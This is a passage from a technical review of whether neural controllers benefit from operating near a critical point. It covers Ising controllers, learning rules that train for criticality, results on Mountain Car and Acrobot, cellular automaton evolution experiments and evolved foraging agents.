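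Kauffman's argument also changes when applied to an Ising controller, whose disordered regime is random rather than chaotic. Suppose one coupling in the three-unit controller is 1 and a mutation changes the other from −0.1 to +0.1. With the sensor at +1, the motor unit's average state changes from −0.001 to +0.001 at β = 0.1, from −0.10 to +0.10 at β = 1.2, and from −0.76 to +0.76 at β = 10. In this example, the landscape is steep for the ordered controller and almost flat for the disordered one.

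Flatness is a problem because the random behaviour also makes fitness hard to measure. *Evolution of Canalizing Boolean Networks* cites earlier work in which adaptive evolution became impossible once the noise in measured fitness exceeded a critical level. An intermediate β may therefore still be best for evolving an Ising controller, but for different reasons from Kauffman's.

### Representing a varied environment

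Hidalgo, Grilli and colleagues (2013), in *Information-based fitness and the emergence of criticality in living systems*, offer a more explicit model of why agents might become critical. An environmental source is a probability distribution P over patterns of N binary variables, and an agent has its own distribution Q over the same patterns. In their main example, the patterns are the on-off states of a cell's genes. P gives the probability that each state is the most suitable one, and Q gives the probability that the cell is actually in it. The agent's fitness falls as the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows:

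D = Σ P(s) ln[P(s)/Q(s)].

D is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is large if the agent rarely produces patterns that the environment often calls for.

In the simplest version, the sources and agents are all Ising networks in which every unit couples equally to every other. A single number determines each distribution, α for a source and β for an agent, and for large networks the critical point is at 1. At each step, the program draws several sources from a pool and calculates each agent's average divergence from them. Agents with a larger average are more likely to die and be replaced by copies of other agents, sometimes with a small mutation. When the pool covered a wide range of α, the agents gathered near the critical point. When the pool was narrow, they specialised in the sources it contained.

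A network's agreement is the square of its average state, which is 0 in a large random network and 1 when all units are the same. The best β makes the agent's mean agreement equal to the average over all the sources. If half the sources are completely random (α = 0) and half are almost completely ordered (α = 10), that average is 0.5. For a large network, the best β is then 1.25, much closer to the critical point than to 5, the midpoint of the two α values. If half the sources are at α = 2 and half at α = 3, the best β is 2.27. Agreement rises steeply just above the critical point and changes slowly further away, so an agent that needs an intermediate level of agreement usually ends up near the critical point.

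The argument mainly assumes that the sources lie on both sides of the transition and that the agent must represent all of them with one setting. An agent that could recognise the current source and adjust β would match each source separately and have no reason to be critical. A controller with sensors can do this to some extent, because each sensor reading changes the distribution of the other units. The argument therefore applies best to variation that the controller cannot detect or has too few parameters to follow.

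The same reasoning can favour a sensitive setting even where there is no critical point. Suppose an agent's units share one adjustable bias but do not interact, so they have no collective behaviour. If half the sources are mostly +1 and half mostly −1, the best bias is zero, which is also where the Fisher information about the bias is highest.

Hidalgo and colleagues also removed the external environment and let 100 agents serve as sources for one another. The program repeatedly picked two agents, and the one that represented the other better was more likely to reproduce. Populations started from three very different distributions all evolved to the peak in Fisher information. When two agents differ by a small amount Δ in β, the one with the higher Fisher information about β, χ, has the advantage, because their divergences from each other differ by about χ′Δ³/6, where χ′ is the slope of χ.

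This benefit is only an advantage over slightly different rivals. Identical agents would represent one another perfectly at any β, so moving to the critical point would not improve those representations. The model also has no actions with consequences, so it does not show that a critical agent would find more food.

### A wide spread of probabilities

Marsili and Roudi (2022), in *Quantifying relevance in learning and inference*, give a reason for criticality that does not depend on a particular task. They study the internal states of a trained network. A state with probability P has a description length of −ln P under the most efficient code. The average description length is the entropy of the states, which they call resolution. Relevance is the entropy of the description length, and is high when the states have many different probabilities.

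Marsili and Roudi reason that two states with similar probabilities may differ only by chance, but two states with very different probabilities must differ in some relevant detail. Resolution equals relevance plus the uncertainty that remains about which state has occurred once its probability is known. They treat this remaining uncertainty as noise, so they look for representations with the highest relevance at a given resolution.

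Heat capacity at β = 1 is the variance of the same coding cost, but maximizing it can give a very different network from maximizing relevance. In the earlier twelve-unit example of phase coexistence, the variance is 17.3, but the coding cost takes only two values, so the relevance is just ln 2, or 0.69.

Suppose instead that the network has nine groups of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 patterns, and almost never enters any others. It spends a ninth of its time in each group, and all patterns within a group are equally likely. Its resolution is about the same, 5.0 compared with 4.9, but its relevance is ln 9, or 2.2, and the variance of its coding cost is only 3.2. Each group has twice as many patterns as the one before, and each pattern is half as probable, so ln n(E) follows a straight line, the shape that accompanies large energy fluctuations at a continuous critical point. Marsili and Roudi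 avoid the variance because it summarizes the coding cost well only if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped.

Tuning β alone may not be enough to reach high relevance. In models of 120 units with couplings of equal strength, Marsili and Roudi found that the relevance at a given resolution depended on which couplings were positive and which were negative, and was lowest when all were positive.

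Theoretical work shows that relevance sets a lower limit on how much information a trained network's states carry about hidden features of its data. This is a good reason to value relevance in a network that has learned from data, but a controller with random weights could have a wide spread of probabilities that has nothing to do with its surroundings. The theory doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its actions, so its application to controllers remains a conjecture.

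### When the best network is more ordered

*Intrinsic noise and deviations from criticality in Boolean gene-regulatory networks* (Villegas, Ruiz-Franco and colleagues, 2016) measured how far the optimum moves when conditions are less favourable. The networks had between 6 and 64 nodes, including three inputs and one output. The hardest task was to report whether the number of active inputs was odd or even. An intermediate task depended on some of the inputs, and the easiest was to reverse one input and ignore the other two. The network had ten time steps after each change of input, and its score depended on the output over the last five.

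The program mutated a network by rewiring a connection and kept the new network if it performed better. It repeated this until the network gave the right output throughout a long test. The average number of connections per node, K, stayed fixed during each run. Villegas and colleagues then compared the K at which networks learned fastest with the K at which a one-node disturbance neither grew nor shrank on average.

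Without added noise, the networks that learned fastest were always slightly subcritical. As networks grew, the K that gave the fastest learning and the critical K both approached about 2, the critical value for large random networks, and the gap between them narrowed. The gap was also smaller for harder tasks. Networks with 16 nodes learned the easiest task about a hundred times faster than the hardest, and K hardly affected how fast they learned the easiest one.

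Noise moved the optimum further into the ordered regime. In one set of runs, nodes took the wrong state with a probability of up to 0.001 per update. In another, random rewiring sometimes persisted even if it reduced performance. In both cases, the optimum moved further from the critical point as noise increased and, except at very low noise levels, no longer moved closer to it in larger networks. Villegas and colleagues reason that a network compensates for external noise by making its own dynamics more orderly. They never found an optimum in the disordered regime.

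These results support the claim about evolution more directly than the claim about performance, because networks far from the boundary could also learn the tasks perfectly, though they took longer. In trained networks with K = 2, a change in an input grew as it spread, while a change elsewhere in the network died out. This suits a controller, which should react to its sensors and ignore internal errors, but a single measure of distance to criticality averages the two responses.

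The boundary in these experiments is the edge of chaos, so the results apply to Ising controllers only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a small controller with noisy sensors and an easy task should work best at a negative δ.

### Testable predictions

Together, the arguments lead to five predictions about controllers.

1. **Performance peaks at the boundary.** If a researcher changes β and keeps everything else fixed, performance should be highest near δ = 0 and fall on both sides. The dynamic-range argument predicts this most directly for tasks with inputs of widely varying strength. Noise should move the peak toward negative δ.
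2. **Selection moves systems there.** Populations that start too ordered and populations that start too disordered should both evolve toward δ = 0, even though the fitness function rewards only the task. If they settle at different distances, the starting point or the task matters more than criticality.
3. **Harder tasks move the optimum closer.** The best δ should approach zero as the correct output depends on more inputs or the environment becomes more varied. On easy tasks, δ should make little difference.
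4. **Near-critical starting points adapt better.** Controllers that start near δ = 0 should improve faster or reach a higher fitness in the same number of generations.
5. **The effect sharpens with network size.** In larger networks, the performance peak should be narrower and closer to the boundary, as long as noise is low. An advantage that stays equally broad at every size would suggest that the controller needs only a moderate amount of randomness, which does not require a critical point.

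## Controllers trained to be critical: two learning rules

In living systems, signs of criticality appear alongside perception, learning and the need to survive, so it is hard to tell what criticality itself contributes. Aguilera and Bedia tried to isolate its contribution by training controllers with criticality as their only goal. They designed two learning rules. The heat-capacity rule raises an approximate heat capacity, and the correlation rule makes a network's correlations resemble those of a magnet at its critical point.

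### A heat capacity that each neuron can compute

*Exploring Criticality as a Generic Adaptive Mechanism* describes the heat-capacity rule. After each trial, the program changes every bias and coupling slightly in the direction that raises the heat capacity, a procedure called gradient ascent.

The ordinary heat capacity is unsuitable as a training objective if each neuron may use only local information. Its gradient with respect to a coupling Jᵢⱼ contains averages such as ⟨E sᵢsⱼ⟩ and ⟨E² sᵢsⱼ⟩, so updating each connection would require the energy of the whole network at every step. That energy depends on all the biases and couplings. In an agent, it would also have to include the environment, which is part of the same loop, but an environment such as a car on a hill has no Ising energy.

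Aguilera and Bedia remove the global energy in two steps. They first replace the entropy of the whole network with the entropy of one neuron's next state, given the current state of the network. This depends only on the neuron's input Hᵢ:

u(Hᵢ) = ln(2 cosh βHᵢ) − βHᵢ tanh βHᵢ.

At β = 1, the state of a neuron with no input is as uncertain as a fair coin flip (u = 0.69), while an input of 2 reduces u to 0.09. The average of u over the states the network visits is the neuron's conditional entropy, and the slope of this average gives a heat capacity as before. But this heat capacity still contains E, because β also affects how often the network visits each state.

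The remaining step gives every neuron its own inverse temperature βᵢ, which multiplies only that neuron's bias and incoming couplings. A small change in βᵢ affects the energy only through the term sᵢHᵢ, which the neuron can compute from its own state and input. The slope with respect to βᵢ gives

C′ᵢ = ⟨(βHᵢ)²/cosh²(βHᵢ)⟩ − β Cov(sᵢHᵢ, u(Hᵢ)),

where every βᵢ is again set to the common value β, which is 1 during training. The first term describes how the neuron's uncertainty changes for a given input. The second describes how the mix of inputs changes. The sum of C′ᵢ over all neurons is the approximate heat capacity C′.

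To find the gradient, Aguilera and Bedia use a general property of the Boltzmann distribution. At β = 1, raising Jᵢⱼ changes the average of any quantity X at the rate ⟨∂X/∂Jᵢⱼ⟩ + Cov(X, sᵢsⱼ). For the averages in C′ᵢ, the result contains only the neuron's state, its input and the state of neuron j. The full update is

hᵢ ← hᵢ + μ ∂C′ᵢ/∂hᵢ − λhᵢ

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ + μ ∂C′ᵢ/∂Jᵢⱼ − λJᵢⱼ.

The learning rate μ is 0.02. The last term, with λ = 0.002, is a penalty that shrinks large parameters.

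The gradient is exact only if the environment also behaves like part of a Boltzmann machine. Aguilera and Bedia defend this assumption by pointing out that a large enough Boltzmann machine can approximate any probability distribution. This only partly justifies it, because the gradient also depends on how the distribution changes when a weight changes. A machine that matches how often the car visits each position may still respond to the motors differently from the car.

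They also dropped the terms in the heat capacity that reflect global interactions. In their test on an 8 × 8 grid with opposite edges joined, C′ peaked at about the same β as the heat capacity that includes the global energy, but less sharply. That test varied only β, whereas learning changes each weight separately and could reach high values of C′ in networks very unlike a grid.

### High values without collective behaviour

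Uncoupled neurons are the simplest such network. The input to each neuron is then just its bias, which never varies, so the covariance is zero and

C′ᵢ = (βhᵢ)²/cosh²(βhᵢ).

This is the specific heat of independent units described earlier, which peaks at 0.44 when βh = 1.2. A high C′ therefore does not prove that the neurons act collectively.

With the published settings, an uncoupled neuron that starts with a bias of 0.01 would increase it to about 1.09, where the penalty balances the gradient. Its heat capacity would then peak at β = 1.1, just above the training value of β = 1. A group of such neurons would show a peak at the same β, although none of them influences any other.

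Couplings can raise C′ᵢ above 0.44, but only if the strength of the neuron's input varies. The covariance term is then positive overall, because the neuron is more predictable when its input is stronger. The variation can come entirely from the sensors. Suppose a neuron receives input only from two sensor units, each with weight w, that switch independently between +1 and −1. The inputs cancel half the time and otherwise add up to ±2w. If changing the neuron's β doesn't affect the sensors, the neuron's real heat capacity is just the first term of the formula.

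| Weight w | Real heat capacity at β = 1 | C′ᵢ at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| 5 | under 0.001 | 1.7 |

The two values agree for small weights, but for large weights C′ᵢ keeps growing in proportion to w even though the neuron has become almost deterministic. Aguilera and Bedia saw a similar pattern with their first version of the rule in *Learning Criticality in an Embodied Boltzmann Machine*, where C′ matched the measured heat capacity at values of β below the peak but not above it. They concluded that treating the environment as a Boltzmann machine works only while the parameters are fairly small, and that the rule may therefore need a penalty.

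Because of the penalty, each parameter stops changing when it equals ten times the gradient of C′ᵢ with respect to it, so C′ᵢ would still rise if the neuron's weights grew a little. This helps explain why the trained controllers approach the heat-capacity peak but stay on its disordered side.

### The car in the valley

Aguilera and Bedia tested the rule on Mountain Car, a standard reinforcement learning problem in which a car starts in a valley between two hills. At each step the engine can change the car's speed by 0.001, while gravity changes it by up to 0.0025. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up either hill, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain momentum.

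The researchers made this harder by capping the speed at 0.045 instead of the usual 0.07. A car needs a speed of about 0.058 at the bottom to coast to a hilltop, so under the lower cap it must also push in the right direction during the climb.

The controller has six sensor units and six neurons. Three sensor units encode the car's horizontal acceleration in binary, and three encode its vertical acceleration. Two neurons control the engine, which pushes right if both are at +1, left if both are at −1, and not at all if they differ. The other four neurons are hidden units.

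Twenty agents started with parameters between −0.01 and 0.01. Each went through 1,000 trials of 5,000 steps, with one update at the end of each trial. Each new trial began with the car where the previous one had left it. After training, each agent ran with frozen weights for a million steps at each of 21 values of β between 0.1 and 10.

Aguilera and Bedia estimated the heat capacity of the neurons from the slope of the conditional entropy, not the full entropy of the network, and found a peak around β = 1. The peak shows that the rule brings controllers to where this measure is large, which is roughly what the rule was designed to do.

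The frequencies of the 4,096 patterns approximately followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common pattern occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. The match extended over almost three orders of magnitude.

To test whether the task alone produced these signs, Aguilera and Bedia evolved another 20 controllers with a similar network to climb as often as possible in 5,000 steps. These controllers did not follow Zipf's law and had no clear heat-capacity peak. This is good evidence that the signs come from the learning rule and not simply from driving the car. It is also evidence against the idea that the task requires a critical controller, because selection for climbing did not produce one. However, the researchers compared the two groups only for signs of criticality and did not report which group climbed better.

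Twelve of the 20 agents trained with the heat-capacity rule could reach a hilltop. These agents failed at low β and began to succeed slightly below β = 1. The agent described in detail climbed only the left hill, because of the sign of the biases on its motor neurons. Five of the other eight never reached a hilltop but showed a similar change in median height and speed, and the remaining three showed no clear change. In the first version of the experiment, with the same training settings, 4 of 10 agents reached a hilltop.

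One reason for the mixed success may be a symmetry in C′. Reversing the sign of every bias and coupling of both motor neurons leaves C′ unchanged, because for the same sensor readings both neurons take the opposite states with the same probabilities. But every push to the left becomes a push to the right, so a controller whose pushes add momentum becomes one whose pushes remove it. Maximizing C′ does not by itself favour the useful controller over its mirror image.

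The success rate is also hard to compare with chance. In the first version, 6.3% of controllers with random parameters between −1 and 1 reached a hilltop within 1,000 steps, but the researchers gave the trained agents 50,000 steps when measuring success. If every 1,000 steps gave a random controller an independent 6.3% chance, 96% would succeed within 50,000. The true figure is probably much lower, because many random controllers can never climb, but a fair comparison would give both groups the same number of steps. Aguilera and Bedia also chose the type of sensor and the speed cap after seeing how often trained agents succeeded with each combination. They wanted a task that was feasible but not too easy, so the success rate of 12 in 20 partly reflects that choice.

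The random controllers give a further reason for doubt, because the heat capacity of new networks with weights in the same range peaked near β = 1 in the experiments of Khajehabdollahi and colleagues. If that also holds for these similar networks, many of the random controllers were already near a peak, yet few of them climbed in the time allowed.

### Information that appears only in combination

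Aguilera and Bedia next measured the mutual information between the sensors, hidden neurons and motor neurons at different values of β. Mutual information is how much knowing the state of one group reduces uncertainty about another. As β rose through 1, the entropy of the hidden neurons fell sharply and the mutual information between groups increased, especially between sensors and motors. The groups went from varying a lot but independently to varying less but together.

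A balance between the two might maximize synergy, the information about one group that is available only from the other two in combination. The standard example is a bit that is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1. Either bit alone tells you nothing about it, and both together determine it, so the synergy is one bit. For groups Y, X₁ and X₂, the formula is

Ψ(Y; X₁, X₂) = I(Y; X₁, X₂) − I(Y; X₁) − I(Y; X₂) + I_min,

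where I is mutual information and I_min is the information about Y that X₁ and X₂ both contain.

Aguilera and Bedia conclude in the 2018 paper that interactions between the groups are greatest at the β used in training, but synergy about the sensors and about the motors peaked at β below 1, and synergy about the hidden neurons peaked at a higher value. In the paper's first version, synergy about the motors instead increased at larger β, as did synergy about the hidden neurons. They also caution that researchers still disagree about how to define synergy. The results support a change in how the groups interact somewhere around β = 1, but they don't show that a single setting maximizes every kind of interaction.

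They suggest that the peaks differ because the car moves deterministically. Less random neurons therefore transmit sensor information to the motors more effectively, which favours a high β. The three-unit controller described earlier behaves the same way.

### Copying correlations from a critical magnet

The correlation rule does not use heat capacity during training. It is based on universality, the finding that physically different systems can behave identically near their critical points. For example, correlations in square, triangular and hexagonal Ising grids all fall with distance r as r^(−1/4) at the critical point. Aguilera and Bedia hypothesized that a network with the same distribution of correlations might be close to a similar critical point.

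Universality means that correlations fall off with distance in the same way across critical grids. It does not guarantee that every network with similar correlation values is critical. A controller also has no distances between its units, so the rule keeps the correlation values but discards the grid positions they came from. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether matching these values makes a controller critical.

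The procedure has three stages.

1. **Sampling.** The researchers simulated a 20 × 20 grid with joined edges at its critical temperature. After 100,000 initial updates they collected a million samples and computed the correlation cᵢⱼ = ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ for pairs of units. They then gave every unit in the new network a random selection from these values, one for each connection.
2. **Sorting.** During training, each unit ranks its connections by their current correlation and assigns its target values in the same order. If three connections have correlations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the targets are 0.70, 0.52 and 0.55, they receive targets of 0.52, 0.70 and 0.55 respectively. Sorting leaves the network free to decide which connections will be strong.
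3. **Updating.** The program compares each measured average with its target and corrects the parameters.

Finding parameters that produce given averages is called the inverse Ising problem. The update for it is

hᵢ ← hᵢ + μ(mᵢ* − mᵢ)

Jᵢⱼ ← Jᵢⱼ + μ(cᵢⱼ* − cᵢⱼ),

where mᵢ is the average state of unit i, the asterisks mark targets and μ is 0.01. All the targets mᵢ* are zero, so no unit should favour +1 or −1 overall. In the example, the connection with a correlation of 0.1 and a target of 0.52 has its coupling increased by 0.0042. The correction is local, because it uses only the states of the two units that the connection joins.

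Aguilera and Bedia first applied the rule to isolated networks of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units, with ten networks of each size. They stopped after 1,000 updates without waiting for the learning to settle, because they wanted only the overall distribution of correlations. All the heat-capacity curves peaked at about β = 1, the peaks grew with network size, and the values were similar to those of the original kind of grid. But the couplings were nothing like a grid's, since they had both signs and were completely different in every run.

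This is stronger evidence than the car experiment with the heat-capacity rule, because training here never used heat capacity, yet the peak appeared. The largest of the five sizes is also 16 times the smallest. Aguilera and Bedia describe the growth as a divergence, but five sizes are too few to rule out that it levels off at larger sizes.

The same targets may also not suit every size of network. The rule takes its targets from the 20 × 20 grid however large the new network is, but the average correlation on a critical grid with joined edges falls with size, from about 0.65 for 8 × 8 units to 0.52 for 20 × 20 and 0.35 for 100 × 100. In the large, equally coupled networks described earlier, an average correlation of 0.5 requires a β about 1.25 times the critical value, which is in the ordered phase. A fixed list of correlations therefore cannot identify the critical point at all sizes in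 every kind of network. The learned couplings are far from equal, however, so the comparison with equally coupled networks does not establish where the trained networks are relative to the critical point.

### The car and the double pendulum

Aguilera and Bedia used this rule to train controllers with four sensor units, two motor units and between 1 and 64 hidden units. The sensors and motors connect only to hidden units, which also connect to one another. Each controller drives either the car from the previous experiment or an Acrobot, a double pendulum that has to swing its tip high. The Acrobot's only motor acts at the joint between its two links. To make the task harder, the researchers increased the mass of each link from 1 to 1.75.

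The sensors encode the speed of the car or of the pendulum's first link as four binary digits. Aguilera and Bedia trained ten agents at each of seven sizes for each task, again for 1,000 trials of 5,000 steps. All parameters started at zero, and the agent returned to its starting position every 50,000 steps.

They then applied the entropy method described earlier. In controllers with up to 16 hidden units, the entropy of the hidden units fell near β = 1, and in larger controllers the fall was sharper and closer to 1. The heat-capacity peak grew each time the number of hidden units doubled. The peak would grow somewhat even if the units were independent, so the sharper fall and its shift toward β = 1 are better evidence of criticality than the peak's height.

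The peak of the measure based on the four sensor units also grew with controller size, in controllers with up to 64 hidden units. This measure always uses four units, so the growth cannot come from measuring more units, but it could come from a change in how the car or pendulum moves.

The speed reading gives each sensor unit a bias of +1 or −1 rather than fixing its state, and the unit then updates at random like any other. Without influence from the hidden units, a sensor would match the reading 82% of the time at β = 0.75, 88% at β = 1 and 92% at β = 1.2. Changing β therefore also changes how accurately the agent perceives its speed. A single unit with a bias of 1 has a heat-capacity peak at β = 1.2, which could account for part of the peak in the sensor measure, but not for that peak's growth with the number of hidden units.

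The patterns of all the units approximately followed Zipf's law in runs of 100 million steps at β = 1. Aguilera and Bedia acknowledge that a power law alone does not establish criticality, and they rely on it only together with the heat capacity.

*Criticality as It Could Be* used the first version of the correlation rule, with six hidden units and 21 values of β. Mutual information between the sensors and the other units peaked very close to β = 1 in both tasks. Some of the car controllers had a smaller transition at a higher β in addition to the one near β = 1.

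### Behaviour on either side of β = 1

Aguilera and Bedia illustrate the agents' behaviour using controllers with 64 hidden units. The car never reached a hilltop at β = 0.75, but it did at β = 1, where its path varied widely. At β = 1.2, it moved more rigidly from one hilltop to the other. The Acrobot could also reach the top at β = 1, with a wide range of movements, and its behaviour became less varied when β was higher or lower.

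The car's behaviour does not match the prediction that performance peaks at the boundary and falls on both sides. At β = 1.2, the car travels from hilltop to hilltop, so it still solves the problem, perhaps more reliably. The variety of its movement does peak around β = 1. Aguilera and Bedia regard variety as useful because it lets an agent find solutions that nobody designed it to find, and they compare it to play. Variety might help an agent that later has to learn a new task, but these experiments did not include a new task.

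The learned correlations suggest a simpler explanation for the car's success. In Aguilera and Bedia's example controller with 64 hidden units, all the correlations lie between about 0.5 and 0.7, although the couplings range from about −0.3 to 0.3. The units therefore tend to agree, so the motor units tend to be at +1 when the speed sensors are. If the sensors' four digits form an ordinary binary number that increases from full speed left to full speed right, the leading digit is +1 whenever the car is moving right. The motors then tend to push the car in the direction it is already moving, which is the way to climb out of the valley.

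On this explanation, the car needs positive correlations between its sensors and motors, and little enough noise for them to take effect. A network can meet both conditions without being critical. The explanation also fits the behaviour at β = 1.2, where less noise makes the same strategy more rigid. It is less clear whether the explanation applies to the Acrobot, because its motor does not act directly on the link whose speed the sensors measure.

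Aguilera and Bedia report that the change in behaviour was similar in all agents and at all network sizes. If this includes the smallest controllers, which have a single hidden unit, the change cannot require a transition among many units.

They also looked for a transition in the whole agent's behaviour. They computed χ = β d⟨y⟩/dβ, where ⟨y⟩ is the agent's average height, and found a sharp change around β = 1. The peak in χ grew with controller size, but less evenly than the heat capacity did, and they say that further tests would be needed to show that the agent and its environment are critical together. A critical part doesn't make the larger system critical. *Emergent Macro-Criticality from Micro-Critical Agents* (Bessone and Plantec, 2026) found this in groups of 256 agents that signal to one another with lights.

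### The missing comparisons

To show that the tasks were difficult, the researchers tested 1,000 controllers with random parameters between −2 and 2. Only 6.1% reached a hilltop within 1,000 steps, and 3.1% swung the Acrobot above a height of 1.8 within 5,000 steps. The first version of the work used the same speed cap and link mass but reported rates of 11.2% and 7.7%, so the rates evidently depend on details of the controller as well as on the task.

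These rates show that a random controller seldom succeeds quickly, but they don't establish that criticality is what helps the trained agents, because training also changes the signs of the correlations, the balance of the motor units and the size of the weights. Aguilera and Bedia do not test the trained agents under the same time limits, and their paper on the correlation rule does not compare them with controllers that learn from a reward. The heat-capacity paper includes controllers evolved for the task but does not compare success rates.

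Changing the targets would test the correlation rule more directly. A researcher could sample correlations from the same grid above and below the critical temperature, train controllers on each set and compare how well they climb. If controllers with somewhat stronger, non-critical correlations did as well or better, the direction and strength of the correlations would explain the result. For the heat-capacity rule, the equivalent test is to train controllers toward different values of C′ and give them all the same time to reach a hilltop.

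*Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) compares a rule of this kind with training for a task in image classifiers. The rule is local and targets the boundary between signals fading and signals growing as they pass through a network's layers. Each neuron measures how much its output varies across a batch of images. If it varies less than the images do on average, the rule strengthens some of the neuron's incoming connections, and if it varies more, the rule weakens some. Networks whose initial weights were scaled by factors from 0.25 to 2 all converged to the boundary, with a largest Lyapunov exponent close to zero.

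The researchers then combined the rule with ordinary training to recognize handwritten digits. Ordinary training alone moved the networks into the supercritical regime and gave the highest accuracy. Stronger versions of the local rule kept the networks closer to the boundary but made them less accurate. The rule's weight changes also pointed slightly against those that improved classification.

This is evidence that pushing a network toward a critical point can interfere with a task, although a classifier has no body or environment and the boundary is different. Part of the loss of accuracy may also come from the rule itself, which changes randomly chosen connections by a fixed amount even when the network is already at the boundary. These changes could damage what the network has learned. Rescaling whole layers by a common factor would keep a network near the boundary without this noise,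 and would show more clearly whether criticality itself lowers accuracy.

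## Evolved controllers: which regime does selection choose?

Aguilera and Bedia's learning rules reward a controller for being close to critical and ignore the task. Evolution experiments instead reward only task performance, let the network's parameters vary, and record where the population ends up relative to the critical boundary. They therefore test the prediction that selection moves populations toward the boundary from both sides.

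### Cellular automata that take a vote

Norman Packard ran an experiment of this kind in 1988. He evolved rules for a row of two-state cells, in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of three neighbours on each side. Seven cells have 128 possible patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 entries, each 0 or 1. The goal was for all cells to end at 1 if more than half started at 1, and at 0 otherwise. Each cell's update depends on only seven cells, so information about the majority has to travel along the row.

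Langton's parameter λ is the share of table entries that lead to a non-resting state, which here means the share of 1s. Rules with λ near 0 or 1 soon settle into a fixed pattern, while the average rule near λ = 0.5 is chaotic. There are two boundaries between these behaviors because exchanging 0s and 1s turns a rule with a λ of 0.2 into an equivalent rule with a λ of 0.8. Packard placed the boundaries at about 0.25 and 0.80 by measuring how fast a small difference spreads along the row. His initial rules covered all values of λ evenly. After 100 generations they had gathered around 0.24 and 0.83, and he took this as evidence that evolution selects rules near the transition to chaos.

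Mitchell and colleagues ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules per run and a row of 149 cells. In each generation they tested every rule on 300 starting rows. After 100 generations the rules clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none remained near Packard's boundaries.

The task favours λ values near 0.5 because it treats 0s and 1s alike. If most of a rule's entries are 0, some rows with a majority of 1s will lose 1s at the next step, and the rule will give the wrong answer if that majority disappears. A rule that Gacs, Kurdyumov and Levin designed by hand has a λ of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98 out of 1, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95. Its λ falls in the middle of the chaotic range, but its behaviour is not chaotic, because λ predicts only how an average rule behaves and rules with the same λ differ widely.

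Selection does not account for all of this movement, since mutation alone pushes the population in the same direction. At the mutation rate that Mitchell and colleagues used, a rule with 32 ones and 96 zeros gains about 2.9 ones and loses about one each time it mutates, because it has more zeros to flip. When they chose the surviving rules at random instead of by score, most of the population drifted to a fraction of ones around 0.5 within ten generations.

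Selection began to have its own effect after about 35 generations, when the rules in each run specialised and moved slightly to one side of λ = 0.5. In some runs, the rules turned almost every cell to 0 unless the row contained a large block of 1s, which they then enlarged. A low λ helps this strategy because it makes a false block of 1s less likely to form. Other runs evolved the same strategy with 0s and 1s swapped and with a high λ. The two peaks therefore come from two versions of one strategy and are unrelated to the two boundaries.

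Nobody has explained why Packard's result was so different. His program penalised new rules that closely resembled existing ones, but when Mitchell and colleagues added a similar penalty, their result hardly changed. They could not obtain all his settings and suspected that his program contained mechanisms he had not reported. An uneven set of test rows may have contributed. If 51% of the rows have a majority of 1s, a rule that turns every cell to 1 starts with a slight advantage, and selection amplifies that advantage while all the rules are still poor. Packard also did not report scores for each value of λ, so his clusters may not have contained the best rules.

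The failed replication removes a piece of evidence for the edge-of-chaos hypothesis but does not refute it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the symmetry of the voting task largely determines the best λ, so the task is a poor test of any general link between computation and chaos.

### Foraging agents that moved toward criticality, then past it

Research on Ising agents began with an attempt to combine selection with training for criticality. *Exploring the Role and Possible Utility of Criticality in Evolutionary Games* describes a 2018 pilot by Khajehabdollahi and Olaf Witkowski in which 50 agents searched for food. One population evolved by selection for the amount eaten. Another was trained with Aguilera and Bedia's correlation rule, using target correlations from an Ising model built on a map of human brain connections. A third used both methods, with six correlation-rule updates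 per generation.

Selection alone produced the best foragers, although they stopped improving after about 250 of the 2,000 generations. The correlation rule alone sharpened the heat-capacity peak but made the agents very bad at finding food. When the program used both, each method undid the other's changes, and fitness rose and fell erratically. Selection seemed to move the networks toward order and the correlation rule toward disorder. But all the networks had started close to their heat-capacity peak, so the shifts were too small to interpret with confidence.

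The next experiments therefore started populations further from the peak. Khajehabdollahi and Witkowski (2020), in *Evolution Towards Criticality in Ising Neural Agents*, found that supercritical populations moved toward criticality, while subcritical populations became fitter but stayed subcritical. The prediction that populations would move toward criticality from both sides held only for the supercritical ones.

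Prosi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2021) revised the other half of the earlier result in *The dynamical regime and its importance for evolvability, task performance and generalization*, using more closely spaced starting points and locating the heat-capacity peak more precisely. Supercritical populations moved toward the peak but continued past it into the ordered regime. Populations that started at the peak also became more ordered and settled at a distance to criticality, δ, of about −0.55, where β is about 3.5 times as high as at the peak.

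The two results can be reconciled. A population that starts at δ = +1 and ends at δ = −0.55 is closer to the peak than when it started, so it has moved toward criticality, but this does not imply that selection was driving it to the peak.

### Fifty foragers and two kinds of evolution

Khajehabdollahi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 with a second evolutionary algorithm, to check that the result did not depend on the choice of algorithm. Fifty agents share a flat world whose opposite edges join, with 100 food particles that reappear elsewhere when eaten. Each agent starts with 2 units of energy, uses energy when it moves and gains energy when it eats. Fitness is an agent's average energy over its lifetime of 2,000 steps. In the simple task an agent eats any food it passes over, while in the hard task it must slow almost to a stop on the food to eat it.

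The agents compete for the same food, so the environment becomes more demanding as the population improves. The researchers chose this setup because the model of Hidalgo and colleagues links varied environments to criticality.

Most controllers have the twelve units described earlier. The larger ones have 28, with 20 hidden units instead of four. Evolution can change which connections exist, their weights and the inverse temperature β, so a population can move to any distance from its heat-capacity peak.

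The genetic algorithm builds each new generation from three groups. The 20 fittest agents survive unchanged. Another 15 are copies of the 10 fittest, each with a 10% chance of mutation. The last 15 are offspring whose weights and β are weighted averages of their two parents' values. A mutation can add or remove a connection, replace one weight with a random value between −2 and 2, and multiply β by a random factor that typically differs from 1 by about 2%.

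The evolution strategy works more like gradient ascent. It keeps one central set of parameters, creates a population of variants by adding random numbers to it, and moves the centre toward the highest-ranked variants. The steps in β are a tenth as large as those in the weights, and six successful agents from earlier generations stay in the population.

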